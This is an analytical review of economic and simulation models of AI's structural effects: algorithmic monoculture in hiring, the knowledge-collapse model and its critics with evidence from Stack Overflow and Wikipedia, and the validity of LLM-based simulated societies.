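"Preference for the first position" is a condition on two independent, equally accurate rankings. It holds if, when the rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in each is still better, on average, than its runner-up. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a committee that has made one hire and needs another. It could hire the runner-up, or meet the next day and rank the remaining candidates again. If the condition holds, it should meet again.

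"Preference for weaker competition" means that a firm hiring second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking. In the illustration, a firm that hires second using a human evaluator gets the best candidate 29% of the time if the first firm also used a human evaluator, and 25% of the time if the first firm used the algorithm.

The theorem states that if both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to use, whatever its rival does, although the two hires would be worth more in total if both firms used humans. The proof runs as follows:

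1. Suppose the algorithm is exactly as accurate as a human. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm then does better with its own evaluator, because an independent ranking is worth more than a shared one.
2. Suppose instead that the algorithm is almost perfect. The same firm now does better with the algorithm.
3. Accuracy can vary smoothly, so at some level in between the firm does equally well either way.
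4. At that level, a firm that shares the algorithm does only as well as a firm with a human evaluator whose rival uses the algorithm. The firm with the human evaluator would do better still if its rival also used a human. Two firms with humans therefore do better than two firms with the algorithm.
5. Making the algorithm very slightly more accurate gives each firm a strict reason to adopt it, without closing the gap in step 4.

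Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow down every driver.

The proof also suggests that the harm disappears once the algorithm is accurate enough. In the illustration, a shared algorithm does better than two humans once it ranks the best candidate last less than 11% of the time. If it still ranks her first 65% of the time, the trap exists only while the chance of ranking her last is between 11% and about 15%. The danger therefore comes from algorithms that are only a little better than the people they replace, and a regulator who tested one on its own would find it an improvement.

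The conditions hold in the Mallows model, a standard description of ranking errors in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They also hold for three candidates when each candidate's score contains a random error from either of two common bell-shaped distributions. But with 15 candidates and the more sharply peaked distribution, one of the conditions, preference for the first position, can fail, and a firm may do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

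In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, monoculture has no effect. The model fills each place in the ranking by a fresh random draw from the remaining candidates, weighted towards the better ones, so the second-ranked candidate is as good a choice as one from an independent ranking. Whether monoculture does harm therefore depends on the pattern of errors in the ranking, which an employer may not know.

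### How much can be lost?

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. One case, with three candidates of evenly spread quality and normally distributed errors, gives a loss of about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets an average value of about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with humans. They also construct cases in which hires cost more than they produce, turning a worthwhile market into a loss-making one. They warn that a small, steady loss could go unnoticed because no crisis would draw attention to it.

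*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2025) allows any number of firms and any number of rankings, shared or private. This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg who co-wrote the 2021 paper. The "price of anarchy" is the total value of hires under the best possible arrangement divided by the total under the worst equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no firm gains by changing its choice alone. The ratio is at most 2 if no candidate has negative value and the rankings are well behaved.

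The proof divides the people hired in the best arrangement into two groups. At the equilibrium, an earlier firm would already have hired some of them, and the rest would still be available when their firm's turn came. If the people already hired account for at least half the value of the best arrangement, the equilibrium has at least half that value, because it includes them. Otherwise, the people still available account for more than half. Each firm could switch to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement and, if the candidate it hires there is still available, expect to hire someone at least as good. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least half the best total.

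"Well behaved" means that, for any two candidates and any two places in the ranking, the better candidate is at least as likely to have the higher place, however the others are ranked. Without this assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. If the wrong order can be up to *k* times as likely as the right one, the limit becomes 1 + *k*². A bias that made the wrong order 25% more likely than the right one would raise the limit from 2 to about 2.6.

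Kleinberg and colleagues find the result reassuring, but a market that lost half the value of its hires would be in serious trouble. The bound is a ceiling on the loss, not an estimate of it. To show that the ceiling can't be lowered, they construct a market with two valuable candidates among a huge number of worthless ones. Every firm chooses a ranking that reliably identifies only the best candidate, although another ranking would lead them to both. Both rankings are shared, so even the best arrangement in this example is a monoculture. The factor of two therefore applies to the loss from selfish choice in general, and sharing an algorithm is only one way that loss can arise.

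### What the models leave out

Raghavan later co-wrote a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which argues that firms could share an algorithm without losing independent opinions if the algorithm combined them. In the paper's simulations, 1,000 candidates have normally distributed values, and each firm sees an imperfect estimate of each value. Hires are best when all firms use an "ensemble" that averages their estimates. They are slightly worse when each firm uses its own estimate, and worst when all firms rely on a single estimate. The harm thus comes from discarding information, which firms can avoid even if they all use the same ranking.

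Hedden and Raghavan concede that such an ensemble may be impractical. The vendor would have to ask every firm's hiring managers for their judgement, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

They also use a formal argument against the worry about individuals. If the number of jobs is fixed, firms sharing an algorithm may change who is left without a job, but not how many people are. A candidate whom one firm passes over may be the next firm's top choice, because the person ranked above them has already taken a job. This argument is weaker when algorithms only screen applications, since a firm might leave a post empty or search for longer.

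The 2021 model has a single round of hiring, so it cannot show what firms learn over time. Hedden and Raghavan examine this with a model in which people repeatedly choose between two options of unknown quality and always take the one with the better record so far. If everyone shares one record, early bad luck can make them all abandon the better option for good, whereas if separate groups keep their own records, at least one group may persist with it. Over a long enough period, society is more likely to end up wrong about which option is better if everyone shares one record. Hedden and Raghavan note that large online platforms reduce this danger by deliberately trying options that look worse.

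The assumption that human evaluators err independently is also doubtful. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examined people who labelled images, judged emotions in video clips or forecast events. For the images, three people were all wrong about the same item 39 times as often as they would have been if they were equally accurate but erred independently. For the clips and the forecasts, this happened 2.7 times as often. Hiring managers may likewise share a prejudice about accents or be impressed by the same confident manner.

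If the second firm's evaluator in the three-candidate illustration reproduces the first one's ranking half the time, the chance of hiring the best candidate with two human evaluators falls from 0.89 to 0.87, the same as with the shared algorithm. The harm depends on how much more alike the algorithm makes the firms' decisions, and in the model those decisions are completely independent before the algorithm is adopted.

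### Tests in hiring and language models

The closest test of the theory so far is a simulation with real résumés, reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Kim, Garg and colleagues first checked whether different models make different mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third of the time by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

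Kim and colleagues then had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings in a simulated labour market. They measured how often firms hired the people whom human raters had scored highest. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model, which agrees with the theory. But firms did best when each used one of five recent models, each from a different company. These models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of independence.

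The simulation supports the idea that independent rankings have value, but it does not test the theorem's main claim, which compares a shared algorithm with less accurate human evaluators. None of the simulated firms used human evaluators.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows that rejections cluster in real hiring data. It covers about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics, through online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than chance would produce. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, rejections matched what independent decisions would produce.

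That comparison probably overstates the effect of sharing a vendor. The experimenters designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, so even independent employers would tend to reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues also did not measure how well anyone performed after being hired, so their data are relevant to the worry about individuals but cannot show whether decisions got worse on average.

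Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, separate agreement about merit from shared prejudice. They asked ten language models to choose between pairs of invented applicants, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models tended to reject rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase seemed to come from the models judging qualifications better and more similarly. But post-training also made the models less favourable to older applicants, and afterwards at least nine models tended to reject 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Such a bias can violate the assumption behind the factor-of-two bound, because it can make a model rank a better older candidate below a worse younger one.

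Even the amount of monoculture depends on how researchers measure it. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data that Kim and colleagues used. When they accounted for some questions being harder than others, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared. The result also depends on which models researchers include, because if all the models are similar, their shared mistakes make a question look hard. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

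A ranking that repeats another firm's mistake doesn't help the firm that hires second, whatever caused the mistake, but the cause matters for the remedy. Switching to another vendor might help if the mistake comes from vendors training their models on the same data, but it won't if the candidate is simply hard to judge. Employers may also be able to restore some variety themselves by rewording the instructions they give a model. Gorecki and Hardt, in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models and found that they resemble one another, but that rewording the instructions makes their decisions somewhat more diverse.

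Of the five senses of "capture", this work clearly achieves one by demonstrating a mechanism. It also provides a limit on the size of the loss, which a causal map could not. It does not forecast that hiring will get worse, because nobody has measured how accurate and independent employers' own evaluators are compared with the algorithms that replace them. Hedden and Raghavan call for natural experiments, in which some employers move towards or away from a shared algorithm for unrelated reasons. To test the theorem, researchers would also need to follow the performance of everyone those employers hired.

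### Is hiring a typical case?

Hiring is unusually easy to model. Each firm makes one choice between two options, all firms want the same thing, and the harm is a fall in a single number. Even so, Kleinberg and Raghavan limited some of their proofs to three candidates because the mathematics was too difficult with more, and they relied on computation for markets with more than two firms. Researchers may find surprising results from formal models mainly where the mathematics is manageable. Those results also attract more attention than models that only confirm what everyone expected.

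Economists have also modelled how reliance on AI could erode a community's shared knowledge. The mechanism in the hiring model could also affect other decisions in which a second opinion serves as a check. If two doctors consult the same diagnostic software, a patient who asks both may get the same mistake twice. But the hiring theorem does not apply directly to this case, because it depends on one firm's hire being unavailable to the next. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work for reasons like this.

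Gradual disempowerment differs from hiring more fundamentally. In the hiring model, firms know what they want, and the algorithm does not change it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will change both what people want and the institutions through which they pursue it, and they have no agreed measure of how much influence people retain. A modeller could still isolate one part of their argument, such as firms reducing human oversight because their rivals do, and test whether the expected loss of influence follows. The hiring case is a reason to try, because the accepted view of normal times turned out to be wrong in a market with only two firms.

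## What happens when a model omits something that matters?

The two-firm hiring model produced a useful surprise even though it leaves out nearly everything about real employers. In other models, a single omission decides the result. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how accurate AI advice could destroy a community's shared knowledge, because people who get good advice stop learning for themselves. The collapse is no longer total if some knowledge keeps arriving from another source, such as experienced experts or AI itself. Because the model consists of explicit equations, critics could show this quickly by adding the missing term.

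### How advice could wear away shared knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish general knowledge, which a whole community can use, from personal knowledge, which concerns one person's circumstances. An investor needs to know how shares and bonds work and how much risk she can take. In their model, personal knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, like a record of every symptom kept by a doctor who does not understand the disease.

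People gain both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system and also learns something that could help others. She does the work for the repair. Her contribution to general knowledge is too small to benefit her noticeably, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work.

In the model, AI advises people on their personal circumstances but adds nothing to general knowledge. People who receive good advice gain less from their own effort, so they put in less. They are better off at first, but they contribute less to the community.

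Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured as 1 divided by the variance of the community's error about the current state of the world. It changes from one period to the next as follows:

next X = 1 / (S + 1/(X + kE)).

E is the total effort people make, and k is how much general knowledge each unit of effort yields. S is how far the world drifts in one period, for example because new diseases appear or markets change. Effort adds kE to the stock of general knowledge, X, and drift then makes part of it outdated. If S is 1 and X is 0.5, contributions of kE = 0.5 keep the stock at 0.5. Without contributions, it falls to 0.33 after one period and 0.25 after two.

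### Why the trap depends on the cost of effort

Each person weighs the benefit of effort e against its burden, eᵃ/a, where a is greater than 1. The smaller the exponent a, the more strongly people respond to incentives. If the benefit of effort falls by 1%, they cut their effort by about 5% when a is 1.2, but by about 2% when a is 1.5.

Suppose the stock X has fallen to 0.01, so the variance of the community's error is 100. If S is 1, drift raises the variance to 101, which reduces X by about 0.0001, or X². In general, the effort needed for upkeep is of order X² when X is small, because drift removes little from knowledge that is already vague.

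People also put in less effort as X falls. Their personal knowledge helps them only if their general knowledge is right too, and when X is small, the chance of that is proportional to the square root of X. After accounting for how strongly people respond to the lower benefit, their effort is of order X to the power 1/(2(a − 1)).

When a is 1.2, that power is 2.5. At X = 0.01, ignoring constants, people supply 0.00001, a tenth of what upkeep requires, so the stock shrinks further. When a is 1.5, the power is 1 and people supply 0.01, a hundred times what upkeep requires, so the stock recovers. A small stock shrinks to zero if a is below 1.25, but grows, however small it is, if a is above 1.25.

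### Two steady states and an accuracy threshold

When a is below 1.25 and AI advice is not too accurate, the community's knowledge can settle at either zero or a high level. The outcome depends on whether the starting stock of knowledge is above or below a tipping point between the two. As the advice becomes more accurate, the tipping point rises and the high level falls. At a certain accuracy they meet and disappear, and beyond that accuracy every community's knowledge ends at zero.

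A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. S is 1, and before AI, people contribute kE = 4X^2.5 if a is 1.2, or kE = 4X if a is 1.5. When a is 1.2, the tipping point is about 0.07 and the high steady state is about 0.70. AI advice then reduces the benefit of people's own effort. The success rate below is the chance that a person gets both the general and the personal judgement right, assuming unaided people get the personal one right 70% of the time.

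| Fall in the benefit of effort | Stock, a = 1.2 | Success rate, a = 1.2 | Stock, a = 1.5 | Success rate, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 42% | 0.80 | 44% |
| 8% | 0.40 | 34% | 0.77 | 45% |
| 9% | 0 | 0% | 0.77 | 45% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 43% |
| 90% | 0 | 0% | 0.04 | 15% |

When the exponent a is 1.2, a slight improvement in the AI's advice turns a damaged community into a ruined one. When a is 1.5, there is no trap, but the stock of general knowledge still sinks towards zero as AI improves. Some general knowledge is therefore lost either way, but the exponent determines whether the loss is sudden and self-sustaining.

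The last column also shows why people can end up worse off as AI gets better. Once advice is fairly accurate, further improvements add little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage because less of it remains. Acemoglu and colleagues prove, under a mild condition on what people already know about their own circumstances, that long-run welfare, which also counts the effort people save, has a single peak, beyond which more accurate advice makes people worse off. The peak may be at zero accuracy, as it appears to be in the example where a is 1.2.

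These results can't be dated because Acemoglu and colleagues do not specify how long a period lasts. The stock also declines very slowly near zero. With S at 1 and no effort, it takes 98 periods to fall from 0.5 to 0.01.

### Deliberately blurring the advice

Since accurate advice discourages learning, Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who adds random noise to the advice, which they call garbling. Under the best policy of this kind, the regulator first suppresses the advice completely, so that people learn for themselves and the stock of knowledge rises above the tipping point. The regulator then allows advice up to the accuracy that maximises long-run welfare. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from Acemoglu's research centre at MIT, describes this as a temporary moratorium followed by a permanent cap.

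The proof uses average welfare over an infinite future to compare policies, so welfare lost during a moratorium of any finite length doesn't affect the average, though it might matter to the people who live through it. The moratorium also fails if the stock is already below the tipping point that exists without AI, which is 0.07 in the example.

Setting the cap would be risky too. In very large communities, the best accuracy approaches 1/a of the accuracy that causes collapse. When a is 1.2, that is 83% of the collapse level, so a regulator who set the cap a little over 20% too high would cause the collapse it was meant to prevent. No one has estimated the value of a for any occupation or for a whole economy.

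In their critical appraisal, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) add that no developer has a reason to make its own product worse, and that an international limit would be hard to define and enforce. They think individual professions could regulate AI advice more easily. They prefer the model's other remedy, pooling human knowledge better through professional bodies, universities and open repositories. In the model, better pooling always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

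However, how the pooling is done may matter. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed a summary back to them. Systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improve learning, but replacing them with one global system makes people worse at learning about at least one subject. A government that relied only on the first model might pay for a global system when local or specialised ones would work better.

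### Experts who maintain knowledge for its own sake

The people in the knowledge-collapse model are all alike, live for one period and learn only for their own benefit. Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out older experts whose main work is keeping knowledge sound and passing it on. Robbins draws on research in evolutionary anthropology about grandmothers, who helped keep their relatives' children alive and supplied decades of experience. A senior surgeon likewise trains juniors for reasons other than improving her own decisions, so AI advice gives her no reason to stop teaching them.

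Robbins proposes adding a term to the law of motion. Suppose experts contribute 0.1 in every period, whatever anyone else does:

next X = 1 / (S + 1/(X + kE + 0.1)).

With S at 1 and no other effort, a stock of zero rises to 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09, in one period. It keeps rising and settles at about 0.27. Zero is no longer a steady state, so total collapse cannot happen.

The change can be large even when the experts contribute little. In the simplified example with a at 1.2, an inflow of 0.1 from experts is about 6% of what everyone contributed before AI. Without this inflow, all general knowledge would be lost if AI reduced the benefit of effort by 10%. With it, the stock settles at about 0.52, because the experts maintain enough knowledge for other people to find learning worthwhile.

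Perfect advice would end all other effort, but it now leaves a success rate of about 40%, compared with 42% before AI. The rate falls to roughly a third at intermediate levels of accuracy, then recovers as accuracy rises further. A regulator who relied on the original model might cap accuracy near the point where people do worst.

Much depends on the size of the inflow. If the inflow were 0.001, zero would still not be a steady state, but the success rate with perfect advice would be only about 14%, which most people would call a collapse.

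The inflow also probably wouldn't stay constant. Today's senior surgeons learned as juniors partly because they had to. If AI advice discourages juniors from learning, there will be fewer senior experts a generation later. Robbins's term removes the trap only while the supply of experts lasts, and a fuller model would have to explain where experts come from.

Acemoglu and colleagues had already proved a similar result, as Robbins points out. In an extension of their model, AI produces "synthetic data", new general knowledge that doesn't rely on human learning, at a fixed rate, which keeps the lowest steady state above zero. They also prove that more accurate advice still reduces both the highest and lowest steady states, so they regard their main conclusion as intact. That is a fair reading of the claim that advice erodes shared knowledge, but the collapse in the paper's title happens only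 if there is no inflow of such knowledge.

### Knowledge that AI produces

Kallel and El Louadi go further and let AI's contribution grow with its accuracy. They add a term γA, where A is what AI produces and γ is the rate at which this adds to the stock of general knowledge. More accurate AI then discourages human learning but adds more knowledge of its own. In the simplified example where AI reduces the benefit of effort by 10%, it would have to contribute about 0.7 per period, or about two fifths of what people used to contribute, to keep the stock at its former level. If it contributed more, general knowledge would grow.

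In some fields, AI's contribution is plainly above zero. It has predicted protein structures that any biologist can use, and it produces mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can make real discoveries where such checks exist, but defend their baseline for fields where verification is slow or expensive. A model of mathematics may therefore need different terms from a model of social work.

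AI may also make human effort more productive. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of a clinician who uses an assistant to turn a difficult case into a published report, which raises k. Acemoglu and colleagues find that even if more accurate AI also pools human knowledge better, general knowledge still vanishes in the limit unless pooling improves exponentially with accuracy, at a rate that depends on a.

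### Evidence from Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

The clearest evidence that AI discourages public contributions comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two served Russian and Chinese programmers, who had limited access to ChatGPT, and two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT then handled poorly. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites.

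Experienced users also posted less. Those who had already written more than 100 posts wrote about 15% fewer, and the drop was mainly in answers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering became less rewarding as fewer people visited the site. This counts against Robbins's assumption that experts keep contributing whatever others do, although frequent posters on a website are only a rough stand-in for the senior practitioners Robbins has in mind.

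Stack Overflow received 207,204 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and only 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). AI cannot account for all of this decline. The yearly total had already fallen from about 2.2 million in 2016 to 1.3 million in 2022, and many newcomers complained of hostile moderation. But by 2025 the total had dropped to about 109,000.

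On Wikipedia the effect is weaker. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) asked the model behind ChatGPT to write encyclopedia articles and compared them with the real ones. Recently created articles that the model could imitate well lost readers relative to those it could not. They may also have received fewer edits, but that result was not statistically significant at the usual level. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar also worked on this study, but their paper on knowledge collapse overstates its findings by citing it for a decline in both reading and writing.

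*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared languages spoken where ChatGPT was available with languages spoken where it was not, and found no evidence that ChatGPT affected edits or the number of editors. The paper suggests that editing may have held up because it is a social activity. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) reports that language models make it easier for newcomers to take part but also raise the standard expected of contributions.

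All these studies measure contributions, which correspond to kE in the model, but none measures X, the general knowledge people can draw on. Programmers may have moved their reasoning from a public website to private chats and company documents, as Kallel and El Louadi point out. They may also be spending the time they save on harder problems whose solutions they publish. Even if questions fall sharply, researchers can't estimate the value of a without knowing how much AI has reduced the benefit of asking.

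Kallel and El Louadi suggest studying firms that introduce AI assistants at different times and counting each team's public contributions before and after. They warn that this would measure the short-run response, but the model depends on the long-run one. The response could also differ widely between fields because of professional norms, since doctors must complete years of training however good the software is, and hobby programmers don't have to understand their own code.

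### What a critic can do with an equation

Even a reliable estimate of a would not settle whether the trap exists, because the answer also depends on how general knowledge grows with effort. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that it grows in proportion to effort. In another extension, they let it grow with effort raised to a power β, and the critical value of a becomes 1 + β/4. If a is 1.2, the trap disappears once β is below 0.8.

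How knowledge goes out of date also matters. In Kallel and El Louadi's own sketch of the model, the stock loses a fixed fraction each period, so upkeep is proportional to X instead of X². If people supplied effort as in the original, the trap would exist for any a below 1.5, and some occupations would be safe under one equation but in danger under the other.

Readers can also use a model's equations to check what critics attribute to it. In the original equations, the accuracy of AI advice is fixed, and the advice becomes useless because nobody has the general knowledge to apply it. Kallel and El Louadi instead treat worsening advice as the model's most distinctive prediction, because AI learns from the knowledge that people stop producing. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) does include a decline in AI quality, which happens as developers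 train AI on AI-generated material. In that model, people's individually sensible decisions to use AI can still leave everyone worse off.

Omissions have reversed results in other models too. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying need not make a population better off, because copiers depend on others to keep learning about a changing world. The paradox persisted when people could copy from an AI system, but disappeared when they could notice that a copied answer had failed and learn for themselves instead.

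Objections made only in words are harder to assess. Fetzer, in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, argues that the model omits how financial markets and online platforms reward companies for predicting people's behaviour and give them little reason to maintain shared knowledge. This may be a more important omission than Robbins's, but Fetzer does not say which term it would change or by how much. Chan (2026), in *AI and the Collapse of the www*, formally models a related concern. In that model, AI answers divert the visits that pay for web content, and information that is expensive to produce can then fall below the level at which it sustains itself, even if the answers are accurate.

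Some omitted factors have no obvious place in an equation yet. Kallel and El Louadi object that the model's two kinds of knowledge are fixed in advance, so it can represent the loss of old skills but not the appearance of new ones, such as judging and directing the work of AI systems. They recall that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, feared writing would make people forgetful, but writing extended what people could remember and share. Until someone specifies what the new skills are and how people acquire them, nobody can calculate whether those skills would make up for the loss.

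## Can simulated societies of AI agents do better?

Agent-based models, unlike the knowledge-collapse model, can simulate people who differ from one another. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to play these people, who can then remember, argue and object. Most equations and causal maps leave out such behavior. The simulated people predict survey answers fairly well, but they vary less than real people do, and nobody has shown that a society made of them would change as a real one does.

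### One pattern, many possible causes

The economist Thomas Schelling published the best-known agent-based model in 1971, to study segregated neighbourhoods. In a simple version, households from two groups live on a grid with some empty places. Each edge of the grid joins the opposite edge, and every household has up to eight neighbours. A household stays if at least three neighbours belong to its own group. Otherwise, it moves to an empty place where at least three neighbours do.

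A checkerboard pattern with a few widely scattered gaps would suit everyone, because each household would have at least three neighbours of its own group. But if a household has four such neighbours and two of them leave for jobs elsewhere, it has too few left and moves too. Others nearby then lose a similar neighbour, and some of them may also leave. Movers settle where their own group is already well represented, which makes those places more uniform. The grid ends up divided into separate blocks, although every household would have accepted being in a minority.

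The separation is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, since one household behaving differently would hardly change it. But Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, point out that the model assumes the two groups and their preferences, and a serious study of a real city would have to explain both.

Other rules could produce the same map. Banks might refuse mortgages in some districts, or one group might be unable to afford rents in the other's neighbourhoods. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) note in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that an agent-based model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that it produced the pattern in reality. The difference matters for policy, because a law against discriminatory lending would do little about segregation caused by neighbours' preferences.

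A model with many adjustable settings can fit almost any data, so a close match is weak evidence that the model is right. Agent-based modelling also had a replication crisis. Researchers could rarely reproduce published models, and some findings turned out to be caused by software bugs.

### How a language model plays a person

Critics also complained that real people do not follow a handful of if-then rules. *Generative Agents* (2023) offered an alternative by having a language model play the inhabitants of a small virtual town called Smallville. A generative social simulation of an accounting firm that adopts AI software might work like this:

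1. The researcher writes a persona for each employee, such as a 58-year-old accountant who distrusts new software. Personas may be invented or drawn from survey data.
2. A memory file records what happens to her, including a colleague's remark that the software missed an error.
3. At each step, a program combines her persona, the relevant memories and the current situation into a prompt, and asks the language model what she does next.
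4. The program turns the reply into an action. For example, she checks the software's figures by hand.
5. Her colleagues see this, and it enters their memories and later prompts.
6. After many steps, the researcher counts how many employees still check the software.

In a simulated society of AI agents, the modeler doesn't have to write a rule for how distrust spreads. Törnberg and Uitermark see an opportunity in these simulations because the agents can interpret events, dispute norms and persuade one another, which Jedlička complained that causal maps leave out. But they say the new simulations still do not address how institutions and inherited inequalities shape what people do.

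### How closely simulated people match real ones

The strongest evidence comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2026). An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. A language model then received what one person had said and predicted that person's other answers. The participants answered again two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

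| Way of predicting answers to the General Social Survey | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Language model given demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Language model given interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks earlier | 79.5% |

Given only demographic facts, the language model barely beat a method that ignores the individual. Many simulations give their agents little more than that. Even with the full interviews, the model predicted choices in the economic games no better than the average choice did. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that would earn them the most money. This is a serious weakness for studying structural harm, which often depends on how people respond to incentives.

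Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, set a harder test by asking people and their simulated "twins" new questions on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation. Each twin was given its human's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between twins and humans was only about 0.20. On a measure of how close the simulated answers were to the humans' answers, the twins scored 0.748, while simulated people given only demographic facts scored 0.746.

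People's average reactions are easier to predict than their individual ones. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses to 70 survey experiments. The effects it predicted correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes models trained on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies the models had not seen, their answers matched the spread of human answers 12 to 13% better than GPT-4o's did.

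In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) trained a model on published statistics from about 40 countries. On familiar kinds of opinion survey, it correctly predicted whether a group would be above or below the national average 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a conventional statistical model. On new questions, it was less accurate than general-purpose language models. Imam founded the company that sells the system.

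In all these tests, simulated people answer questions without influencing one another, so the tests assess individuals and groups, not a society. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns that researchers often treat convincing agents as evidence that the whole simulation is valid.

### Why too little variety matters

Simulated people also resemble one another too much. In the study by Park and colleagues, the standard deviation of simulated answers based on demographic facts was only 70% of that of real answers. Using interviews and surveys raised this to 87%. According to *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), a large study of digital twins found that they varied less than humans on 154 of 164 outcomes. Newer language models do not necessarily do better, since Park and colleagues found little of this loss of variation in the older GPT-4o.

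Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, trace the problem to training, which rewards a model for producing common expressions and discourages rare ones. They call the result an "average persona". In a game where players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human guesses, around 33, 50 and 66, but rarely made the others.

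That can be harmless if a researcher only wants an average, but some social changes start with a few unusual people. Suppose 100 employees will each stop checking an AI system's work once enough colleagues have stopped. One will stop even if nobody else has, another will stop after one colleague does, another after two, and so on up to 99. The first person stops, which is enough for the second to stop, and eventually all 100 do.

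Suppose a simulation gets the average right, at 49.5 colleagues, but has only 87% of the real spread. Its least cautious employee then needs about six colleagues to stop checking first, so nobody in the simulation ever stops, whereas everyone in the real group does. The same small loss of variety could hide resistance that begins with a few determined people.

Simulations can also exaggerate contagion. Larooij and Törnberg describe one in which the agents were more likely than people to follow an earlier like or dislike of an online comment.

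Wu and colleagues do not reject the method. A version of Schelling's model with language-model agents still produced segregation, because that pattern requires little variety in behaviour. They advise researchers to report the spread of behaviour as well as its average, and to claim only qualitative patterns when the spread is too small. Of the 21 studies they reviewed, nine addressed questions that depend heavily on variety, but only four of those checked both the average and the spread.

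### Judging a whole simulated society

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 generative social simulations published by March 2025. In 22 of them, the main evidence was subjective, such as whether human judges or another language model found the behaviour believable. Studies that used data often measured the wrong thing. For example, a simulation meant to test a social network's ranking algorithm might show that its posts resemble real ones, even though the timing of users' responses to one another is what matters for the algorithm.

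Most of the studies relied on a single run, even though a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Larooij and Törnberg found that none had adequately tested how sensitive its results were to its settings. Wu and colleagues found at least partial tests in 20 of the 21 studies they reviewed, but nine of those 20 varied only one aspect.

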